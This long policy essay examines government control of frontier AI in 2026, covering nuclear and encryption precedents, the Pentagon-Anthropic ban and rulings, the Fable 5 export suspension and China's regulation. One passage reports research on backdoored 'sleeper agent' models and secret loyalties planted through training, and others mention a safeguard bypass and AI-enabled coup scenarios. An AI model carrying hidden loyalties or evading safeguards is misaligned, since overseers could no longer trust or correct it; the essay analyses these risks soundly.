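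The courts therefore never finally decided whether the state could restrict such code. They had left a similar question open in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb and gave up after similar information appeared elsewhere. Diffie and Landau think the government would almost certainly have lost. So nobody knows whether the US Constitution allows the government to classify an idea that a private person comes up with without its help.

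### Why the cryptography controls gave way

The government loosened its export controls on encryption in steps. In 1996 it moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. In 1998 it freed most products with keys of up to 56 bits. Key length hardly mattered under the rules of January 2000, which required only a one-time review for ordinary retail products. Sales to foreign governments and equipment for large communications networks remained restricted, so the state kept some control over the exports that most threatened its intelligence gathering.

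Public knowledge alone does not explain why the controls on cryptography failed, because the knowledge had been public since 1976 and the controls lasted more than twenty years longer. By the late 1990s they had also become expensive. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the plan to hold copies of keys failed because industry warned of lost growth abroad. Diffie and Landau give more weight to the internet and to open-source software, whose scattered volunteers no licensing office could hold responsible. They add that the government itself wanted to buy cheap commercial products with good security, but its own rules discouraged companies from making them. These explanations fit together well enough, since the controls became both easier to get around once the knowledge was published and more expensive to keep as commerce grew.

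American intelligence agencies could probably intercept communications more easily for years. Companies lost sales, and customers had weaker protection than they could have had. Some of the damage outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using weak export-era encryption, which programmers had never removed.

### How closely does AI resemble either case?

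| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Cryptography | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the first one | Scarce material and huge plants | A few researchers with computers | Scarce chips and huge data centres |
| Making another | Needs new material | Copy the program | Copy the weights |
| What inspectors can find | Plants and material | Very little | Data centres, but not stray copies |
| Private uses | Power and medicine, but none for the bomb | Banking, shopping, private messages | Most work done on a computer |
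| What separates safe from dangerous | Roughly, the level of enrichment | Nothing in the product | Often nothing in the model |
| Who had it first | The state | The state | Companies |

The nuclear comparison works best for training AI models. A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a reactor, and a government could license data centres on terms like those of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, with private ownership, inspections and a government right to step in during an emergency.

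The comparison with nuclear fuel no longer holds once the model exists. The commission could order fuel returned because someone had to be holding it. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and published weights, like PGP, can't be recalled. Running a frontier model takes far more hardware than running an email program, which offers some protection, but a thief can rent chips. Rivals may also build something similar within months.

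Khanna accepts the analogy only for frontier models. He argues in The Business Times that chips need export controls and testing standards, not state ownership, and that the small firms building applications pose hardly any catastrophic risk. He also predicts that nationalized laboratories would produce slower and less capable AI. The nuclear record only partly supports this prediction, because state-owned laboratories developed weapons very quickly, although contractors ran their daily work.

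Supporters of the analogy can fairly reply that the comparison in Noahpinion rests on how destructive AI could be, and that being easy to copy does not make a weapon less dangerous. If anything, a government that cannot recall a model has more reason to decide before its release. But this only shows why a state might want control. The Atomic Energy Act lasted because the state could also enforce it, at little cost to the rest of the economy.

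A state monopoly would do much more economic harm in AI. In 1946 there was no civilian nuclear industry to shut down, and the commission mostly took over plants that the army already had. Frontier models belong to companies with paying customers throughout the economy, so a ban on private possession would cause the kind of losses that turned industry against the encryption rules, and probably much larger ones. The encryption rules also show the risk of defining dangerous AI by a single number. Officials had to raise their limit on key length from 40 bits to 56 within six years, and then practically abandoned it.

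Secrecy about methods falls between the two cases. AI companies already hide their best training techniques from one another, much as physicists in 1940 hid their results from Germany, and a government could help the companies hide them better. A "born classified" rule for AI, by contrast, would apply to thousands of researchers who have published freely for years, and the government would have to defend it in court on the question that the *Progressive* and Bernstein cases left open.

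*The End of the Foundation Model Era* claims that AI is coming under government authority, as every earlier dual-use technology that changed the balance of state power did. Cryptography is a counterexample. Governments had used it in wars and the NSA considered control of it vital, but it spread beyond government control. The paper also argues, correctly, that a government with its own copy of an open-weight model does not depend on a supplier, who might otherwise change the terms or cut off access. But everyone else can have a copy too, so open weights give the state a capability without the monopoly that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was meant to secure.

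Encryption and nuclear weapons also differ in what happens when more people have them. In 1996 the National Academies panel, most of whose members had security clearances, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm because it protects the people who use it, which nobody would say about private nuclear weapons. AI that repairs software is more like encryption in this respect, since each hospital or bank that uses it becomes harder to attack. AI that designs pathogens is closer to nuclear weapons, because giving more people the ability to make new viruses doesn't protect anyone from those who already have it.

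## What control have governments taken over frontier AI so far?

By December 2026 the US government had intervened four times in how companies supply or release frontier models, but it had not seized an AI company.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Legal basis | What officials wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February to 3 March | Ban on Anthropic's products in government and Pentagon work | Presidential order and two procurement laws | Claude for "all lawful uses" |
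| 2 June | Executive order on early access | President's authority over federal agencies | Up to 30 days with some new models, if developers agree |
| 12 June | Export-control letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations | No access for foreign nationals without a licence |
| June | Request to OpenAI | None, since it was only a request | GPT-5.6 for approved partners only |

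### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave these agencies looser terms than the public. By January 2026, they could use Claude for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. This history comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of the two lawsuits that followed.

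In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude for a new internal platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive explained why on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He says the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He thinks the law has not caught up. He accepts that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but says today's models aren't reliable enough to power them. The limit on weapons could therefore lapse as models improve, while the one on surveillance would presumably last until Congress changed the law.

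Two days earlier Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had given Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one implied Claude was dangerous and the other that it was indispensable. They are hard to reconcile, though a military could sensibly worry about a supplier because it depends on that supplier.

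Anthropic refused, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. Hegseth then announced a wider ban, barring any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March and did not carry out the other threat. On 4 March the official who had written the Pentagon's case against Anthropic emailed Amodei new contract language and told him the two sides were "very close".

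### One ban, two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The California case concerned a 2010 law that lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The case in Washington, D.C. concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

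Judge Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic was not an adversary under the 2010 law, and that Hegseth had no power to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

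By then the Pentagon had narrowed its factual case. It had first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. But the evidence showed that once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems, it cannot change the model, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. The two limits on use exist only in the contract, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them. The government then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version.

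The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for a 2–1 majority, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The company's motives did not matter under the 2018 law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but asked only "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

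The two courts also drew different conclusions from what seem to be the same incidents. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Lin found that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had used the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had promptly fixed the problem. She also found that an Anthropic executive had questioned one military use in a conversation with a software vendor, but Amodei had then told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

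Lin's reading of these incidents seems more persuasive, but the majority had to decide only whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, not whether it was correct. Judges rarely overrule the military on whether a fear is reasonable.

The majority's definition is broad. National Law Review points out that any company able to push updates to its software, or to cut off a customer who doesn't pay, could now count as a supply chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that the government could use the law against any contractor that enforces lawful terms officials dislike. On the other side, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from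 another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason for a designation that also restricts what other companies may use.

Together the rulings let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and its contractors' work for it, but they do not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the request was still pending in early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major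 cases since 2018.

### Early access by agreement

Before June, the government's access to unreleased models depended on agreements with individual companies. On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers to examine their models before release, according to the consultancy EY.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that turned this into a general scheme. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself compel a private company to act. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* sets out the steps. Officials first develop classified tests of how good AI models are at cyber operations, and decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer may then ask whether its model qualifies.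 If it does, the developer can give the government up to 30 days with the model before any other outside partner gets it, and officials help choose those partners. The order expressly states that this part does not authorize compulsory licensing.

According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14. The administration shelved that draft after White House officials and companies worried about its effect on innovation. The final order also directs agencies to speed up their own use of AI in cybersecurity and to prioritize prosecuting AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

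Thirty days is probably long enough for useful testing, since the UK's AI Security Institute published results on Mythos Preview soon after its announcement. The scheme has two larger gaps. The threshold depends on cyber ability, so a model dangerous only in biology would apparently fall outside it. The tests are also classified, so outsiders cannot check whether officials have set the threshold sensibly or applied it equally to every company.

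### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the executive order. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees but not permanent residents. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

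The letter was what Commerce calls an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), nobody had applied export controls to the use of an AI model before.

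The two sides gave different accounts of why it happened. Both agree that researchers at another company, reportedly Amazon, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and that the government learned of it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the export control was a last resort. Anthropic said that the weakness was narrow and exposed no capabilities that other public models lacked. It argued that the government's standard, if applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new frontier releases.

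Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. But Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, which made it look less like a neutral safety decision. According to Anthropic, the government's own testers later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, officials probably overreacted.

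The government relented in two steps. On 26 June Commerce dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organizations named in an annex to its letter, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the wording. In effect, officials had approved a customer list for a private company's model, so the state now decided who could use it, while Anthropic kept the weights.

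On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports the conditions set by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic agreed to hunt for security problems in its models and fix them, to work with officials on standards for later models, and to tell the government when it caught anyone using its models maliciously. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, lend engineers to their tests, and set aside computing power for government research. The company also added a filter that blocks the reported technique but flags harmless coding requests more often.

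Under the executive order, each company could choose whether to provide early access. Four weeks later, Anthropic promised more early access in the same announcement in which it told customers they could use the model again. Its commitments may well be good, and Anthropic says some of them continue earlier work. But a promise a company makes to recover its main product is hardly voluntary in the ordinary sense, and no statute sets its terms.

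### Is using a model an export?

On 15 June, Rozenshtein thought the directive had a plausible legal basis. The letter, which Bloomberg published the next day, makes that basis look weaker. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in specific countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to every foreigner. Commerce also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

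It is harder to establish whether anything left the country. Under the export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has "exported" it to that person's home country. A foreign engineer who works directly on a model's weights probably receives the technology in this sense. But a customer who only asks the model questions never sees its weights or code. In 2016 Commerce said that potential access alone does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

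The government's best reply is that access starts to resemble a transfer if customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. In distillation, someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains an imitation on the answers. Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy from ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules on foreigners inside the country exempt finished programs. Rozenshtein suggests instead treating individual answers as controlled technology when they contain what someone needs to build a cyber weapon. But Commerce's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

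The House of Representatives also seems to have doubted that export controls already covered remote access, since it passed a bill in January to extend them to it. One customer sued over the directive on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. The government had shown that it could take a frontier model off the market within hours, but no court had ruled on whether it was entitled to.

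### The request to OpenAI

The White House dealt with OpenAI more quietly, asking it in June to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (also reported in Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Officials need no legal authority to make such a request, and OpenAI could have refused, but it had reasons to comply. It was discussing a public shareholding with the same administration, and another developer's newest models had gone offline that month on a few hours' notice. OpenAI had widened access at least to some outside security researchers by August, when a version of GPT-5.6 helped them find the PHP flaws.

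An informal request can be quick and flexible, and it avoids a lawsuit, but it leaves outsiders almost nothing to examine. The export letter eventually reached the newspapers and a court, where people could argue about the legal provisions it cited. When officials make an informal request, the public does not learn what standard they applied, and a smaller company that wants the same treatment has no rule to point to.

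### Refusing a use and stopping a release

It is consistent to believe that a company may refuse to let the state use its models for certain purposes and that the state may stop a company from releasing a model. Amodei holds both views. He refused the Pentagon two uses in February, and in June he called for the government to have the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks. A customer refused by one supplier can usually buy elsewhere, but people exposed to a dangerous model never agreed to the risk and can't avoid it by choosing another supplier.

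As of December 2026, the law on refusing the government favours the company more than the September ruling might suggest. Neither court held that Anthropic had to supply Claude without its limits. The courts disagreed about what the government may do to a company that refuses. Anthropic's refusal is easier to defend because Hegseth told the company in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. The case would be harder if only one company could provide an ability the military needed.

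No federal statute clearly empowers an American agency to block the release of a frontier model because it is dangerous. Officials used export law instead, which was a poor fit because they had to write an order about foreigners to address a safety problem that had nothing to do with nationality. Rozenshtein argues that if the federal government wants to switch models on and off, Congress should set standards and a procedure for doing it. Anthropic has said much the same, and objected mainly to how the government acted in June.

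The European Union has put such a power into law. Its AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission's powers to enforce the rules for such models took effect in August 2026. The act provides for prior evaluations and for appeals to a court. The Commission has much less influence than Washington over companies that train their models in California, but developers can read its rules in advance.

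The two questions also affect each other, because a government that can stop any release at its own discretion can punish a company for refusing to allow a particular use of its AI. Anthropic was already suing the administration when the June letter arrived, so observers had reason to wonder whether Commerce was responding to a safety problem or retaliating. Nobody has shown that the directive was retaliation. Published criteria for using this power would have made the suspicion easier to test, and would protect officials who act in good faith as well as companies.

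### What an outright takeover would need

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950. Orders under the act take priority over those of other customers, and a company that wilfully refuses one commits a crime. In 2023 President Biden used the act's information-gathering powers to make developers report their largest training runs. Trump revoked Biden's order on returning to office in January 2025.

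It is uncertain whether the act could have forced Anthropic to drop its limits, and no court has decided the question. Commerce's regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic could have argued that it has never sold Claude for mass surveillance. The government could have answered that the product is the same and only the contract differs. Lin's finding that the limits are purely contractual would support that argument. But if the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to train a new version that no longer refused certain tasks, it would be demanding work the company had never done for anyone.

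The Defense Production Act does not let the president take over a company. The original version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953. A provision of the Selective Service Act of 1948 still allows the president to take possession of a plant, with fair compensation, if its owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote it for factories that make "articles or materials", so the government would have to persuade a court that this phrase covers a data centre or model weights.

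A president who seized an AI company without a statute authorizing it would face a Supreme Court precedent from the Korean War. In April 1952, with American steelworkers about to strike, President Truman feared a shortage of weapons and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies kept their legal title, and their managers stayed on under government instructions. That June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the court ruled 6–3 that the seizure was unlawful. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants in labour disputes.

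Later courts have relied most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. An executive order seizing OpenAI would probably fall between silence and opposition, because Congress has passed laws on emergency production and let the general power to requisition lapse. A new statute authorizing the seizure would remove most of this difficulty, so the steel case mainly protects companies from a president who acts without Congress.

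Anthropic cited the 1952 ruling in challenging Trump's order that agencies stop using Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument, holding that the company had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his authority. A president's legal position is much stronger when he stops buying a company's product than when he seizes its factory.

Even with a statute, the government would have to pay the compensation the Constitution requires, normally market value. The appeals court in Washington noted reports that investors valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion, roughly what the United States spends on defence in a year. Taking only the weights might cost less, but the Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property, and an AI company's weights are among its most valuable secrets. If officials copied the weights and left the company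 the original, the two sides would have to argue about what the company had lost. The company could still serve its customers, but it would have a new competitor or lose the government as a buyer.

Regulation costs a government far less than taking ownership. When a rule limits what owners may do with their property without taking it from them, courts usually require no compensation unless the loss is extreme. A government worried about a dangerous model therefore has a strong financial reason to prefer licences and access rules to ownership.

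### How China steers its AI companies

China routinely does what Washington improvised in June. Since August 2023, any company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that can influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of 2024, regulators had registered 302 such services. Under technical guidance from 2024, developers test their models on a bank of forbidden questions, and a model must refuse at least 95% of them.

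The state therefore has standing authority over release, but it built that authority mainly to control speech. The forbidden questions deal largely with politics and illegal content. Official guidance from September 2025 mentions the risk of AI spreading knowledge about biological and other weapons, but it is not a binding licence condition. The registration rules also leave out models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. Chinese laboratories have published the weights of many of their best models, mostly with the government's encouragement, so dangerous capabilities can spread even though the state has a firm hold on its AI companies.

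Some of the Chinese state's influence over AI companies comes through board seats and Communist Party organizations. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and a leading AI developer, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The US government's much larger stake in Intel came with no board seat. Chinese company law also requires firms to accommodate party organizations, which party rules call for wherever three or more members work. Outsiders can't easily judge how much these groups affect decisions about AI models, and their influence probably varies a good deal between companies.

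The state is also an important customer and supplier. When DeepSeek's models became famous in early 2025, local governments and state-owned companies across China rushed to install them. Many cities also subsidize computing power for AI firms. A laboratory that displeases officials can lose contracts, chips or permission to launch without the state taking ownership of it.

A Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse to let the state use its technology for a particular purpose. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support and cooperate with intelligence work. Officials can also punish one person or company to deter others. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticized financial regulators. Within two weeks they had halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, which would have been the largest listing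 in history. The authorities did this without confiscating Ant, and Ma did not challenge them in court.

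## What could go wrong if the state held a monopoly on powerful AI?

Under a state monopoly on powerful AI, only the government, or those it appoints, may hold frontier models. Critics fear that this would leave people in democracies with as few ways of refusing the state as Chinese companies have. Some predict a coup and others ordinary favouritism, and the evidence for these predictions varies widely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that, because concentrated power is not a catastrophe in itself, anyone who predicts one should explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail.

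### Seizing power with fewer people

A president who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers to surround the parliament, police to arrest opponents, and officials to keep the government running. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn the intended victims. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove this obstacle. A government gives AI more and more military and administrative work because AI is faster and cheaper than people, and engineers train the systems to obey the chain of command. Eventually the leaders no longer need most of the people who could have refused, and a small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy.

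There is good historical evidence that rulers depend on cooperation. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got inside anyway, and 190 of them voted to end martial law. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out, but his troops did not do it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives two older examples in his March 2026 essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. In 1989, East German border guards did not shoot at the crowds who came to the Berlin Wall. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and broke protocol by not reporting an attack.

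Refusals can also fail. In May 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and the army went in under other commanders.

The rest of the argument is a forecast. Patel expects AI to make up 99% of the workforce, including soldiers and police, within 20 years, but no army today could operate without people. Amodei, who worries about drones that obey unlawful orders, admits that a fully automated drone army sounds like science fiction for now.

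Automation would create this danger even if the government bought all its AI from private companies, but a monopoly makes it worse, partly because of what Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call secret loyalties. Someone with access to the training process could make a model that appears to serve the government but really serves one person. Some evidence suggests that such hidden behaviour is hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and his colleagues trained models to misbehave when given a particular trigger, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Loyalty to a politician would be much more complicated than the simple triggers they tested. Forethought, which also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, argues in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a single project could probably hide such a loyalty more easily, because fewer independent experts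 would be able to expose it.

Supporters of state control can reply that a company might seize power too. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, imagines armed forces that depend completely on AI to protect them from other countries' AI, and warns that the leading company could gain unprecedented power. She notes that the top developers are only a few months apart now. The East India Company, which Amodei mentions, is a partial precedent. It had its own army and ruled much of India until the British government took over in 1858.

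Patel accepts much of this. He agrees that if only one organization could build superhuman hackers and robot armies, and might use them to take over the world, it should not be a private company. He opposes a state takeover because he expects many companies to remain competitive. Even if he is wrong about that, it would only show that a sole private holder is dangerous. A government already has an army, police and prisons. Patel says the state starts with the most power, and that AI gives everyone more leverage on the power they already have.

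Democracies' record with nuclear weapons is reassuring about secure custody and civilian command, but it is little evidence of how a government would use AI at home. Democracies have kept these weapons under civilian control for decades, and no leader has turned them on domestic opponents, but a warhead is useless for reading a journalist's email, arresting a judge or winning an election. The American system also does little to divide this power, since the president alone can order a launch. A general-purpose model would help with almost everything a government does, so officials would use it every day, and an unlawful use might look much like a routine one.

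### Lawful surveillance that used to be too much work

Anthropic wanted its limit on surveillance partly because agencies can buy detailed data about Americans without a warrant. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gives an example in an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026). Someone installs a weather app, which needs to know where the phone is, and the app's maker sells the location data. In many areas of national security law, buying and analysing that data does not count as surveillance, because it was for sale. The analysis takes time, so agencies have reserved it for important targets, which has protected most people. Ball says AI would in effect give agencies tens of millions of analysts.

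East Germany shows how much labour mass surveillance used to take. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and many more part-time informers for a population of some 16 million. At the same ratio, the United States today would need about 1.9 million full-time staff.

Patel estimates what it would cost to have AI watch every security camera in America. He assumes 100 million cameras, with a model processing one image from each every ten seconds. Each image takes 1,000 tokens, the small units in which models process text and images, and a million tokens cost 10 cents. At that rate, each camera would cost about $315 a year, and all of them together a little over $30 billion. He also assumes that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year, which would bring the total to about $300 million after two years.

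The arithmetic is right, but it covers only the cost of interpreting the images. Most of these cameras belong to shops, homes and offices, so the government would also have to get the footage and connect the systems. The tenfold fall in price is also an extrapolation. But the conclusion would hold even if the true cost were several times the estimate, because American intelligence agencies already spend roughly $100 billion a year.

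Patel goes too far when he writes that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with a bank, phone company or email provider. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get someone's long-term location records from a phone company. But the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought. So Patel and Ball are right about purchased data, which matters most here.

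The Pentagon answers that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal. Patel responds by citing the documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked in 2013. A 2001 law let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation, and the NSA had persuaded a secret court that this covered Americans' phone records in bulk, since some of them might become useful later. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law did not allow the programme, and Congress ended it. This happened only after an insider had told the public about the programme, and an agency whose analysts were mostly AI systems would have fewer people who could do that.

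*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reports that AI has greatly reduced the cost and labour of surveillance. It gives China's social credit system as an example, but this is fairly weak evidence because much of that system consists of ordinary blacklists kept by courts and regulators. Martin Beraja and his colleagues provide stronger evidence in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition technology after local unrest, and that these purchases then helped suppress further protests.

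The surveillance danger is therefore better supported than the danger of a coup, but it depends less on a monopoly. Patel points out that if the leading companies refuse to help, a government can wait a year or so and run an open-weight model good enough to take notes on a camera feed. Private ownership would delay such surveillance but could not prevent it. He concludes that only laws and political norms can prevent it. Those would have to bind the government whether it built its own models or bought them.

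### When nobody outside government has the technology

A government with a monopoly on powerful AI would be the only party able to test its own claim that a model is too dangerous for the public. When American officials said something similar about Fable 5, Anthropic could answer that other public models had the same abilities, and outside researchers could compare them. The same problem would arise if officials said that a secret model was safe, or that its analysis of someone's bank records proved fraud.

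That person would also struggle to fight the accusation. A tax office or prosecutor with a frontier model could search years of records for violations and draft an answer to every objection within minutes, while the defendant had a human lawyer and perhaps a much weaker model. Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as what the government uses in that action. He suggests that this could be an extension of existing rights to due process or to a lawyer.

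A state with a monopoly on powerful AI could still let defendants use it, since governments already pay defence lawyers to argue against their own prosecutors. But while a lawyer's notes stay in the lawyer's office, a defendant's questions to the only good model would go through the state's computers, and the defence would have to trust that no prosecutor could read them. Giving an independent public defender's office its own copy of the model would help, but the state would then have shared the capability with someone it does not fully control.

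A state monopoly would also weaken AI models' ability to refuse government orders. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) draws on the cypherpunks, activists who promoted encryption because they did not trust governments to follow their own privacy rules. It argues for AI models that behave ethically, so that the technology itself restrains the government. According to Ball, OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon relies on a similar safeguard, a system that could recognise and decline requests for domestic mass surveillance. A state that trained all the powerful models would decide when they should refuse its orders. Even if one government trained them to reject unlawful orders, the next could retrain them to comply.

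The Pentagon's reluctance to depend on a supplier that may refuse is reasonable, and Patel says he would probably have turned down Anthropic's terms too. He compares them to a contract letting Elon Musk cut off the military's satellite internet whenever Musk thought a war lacked approval from Congress. But the military could avoid depending on a supplier by having its own models, without stopping everyone else from having theirs.

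The harm from losing holders outside the state depends on how far the public's models lag behind the government's. If the gap were only a few months, experts could still check most official claims and lawyers could still mount a decent defence. Forethought expects a single project to leave the public further behind, because without competitors it would have much less reason to sell its best systems. That prediction is plausible but untested, since nobody has yet tried such a monopoly.

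### Safety powers as punishment and reward

The fear that officials will misuse their powers over AI has the most recent evidence behind it. Ball accepts that the Pentagon may ask for "all lawful uses" of Claude, but he is alarmed by the punishment it chose when Anthropic refused, a "supply chain risk" label that the government normally applies to companies from hostile countries. Officials who defended the label kept bringing up Anthropic's supposedly liberal politics. Anthropic alleged that officials had also phoned its customers and encouraged them to leave, pressure that is very hard to challenge in court.

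Ball summarises the government's position as a threat to destroy any company that won't do business on its terms. When he worked at the White House, he told foreign governments that they would be dealing with Microsoft, not Washington, and he thinks such episodes make that assurance harder to believe. Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’* quotes him calling the affair a "death rattle of the old republic". Judge Lin later found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them, which supports much of his account, although the appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation.

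Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argues that the supply chain law should probably be repealed, even though it is useful against foreign firms such as Huawei, because the government has shown it can't use the law responsibly. That seems too drastic. Congress could let agencies keep using the law against foreign adversaries but require a hearing before they use it against an American company.

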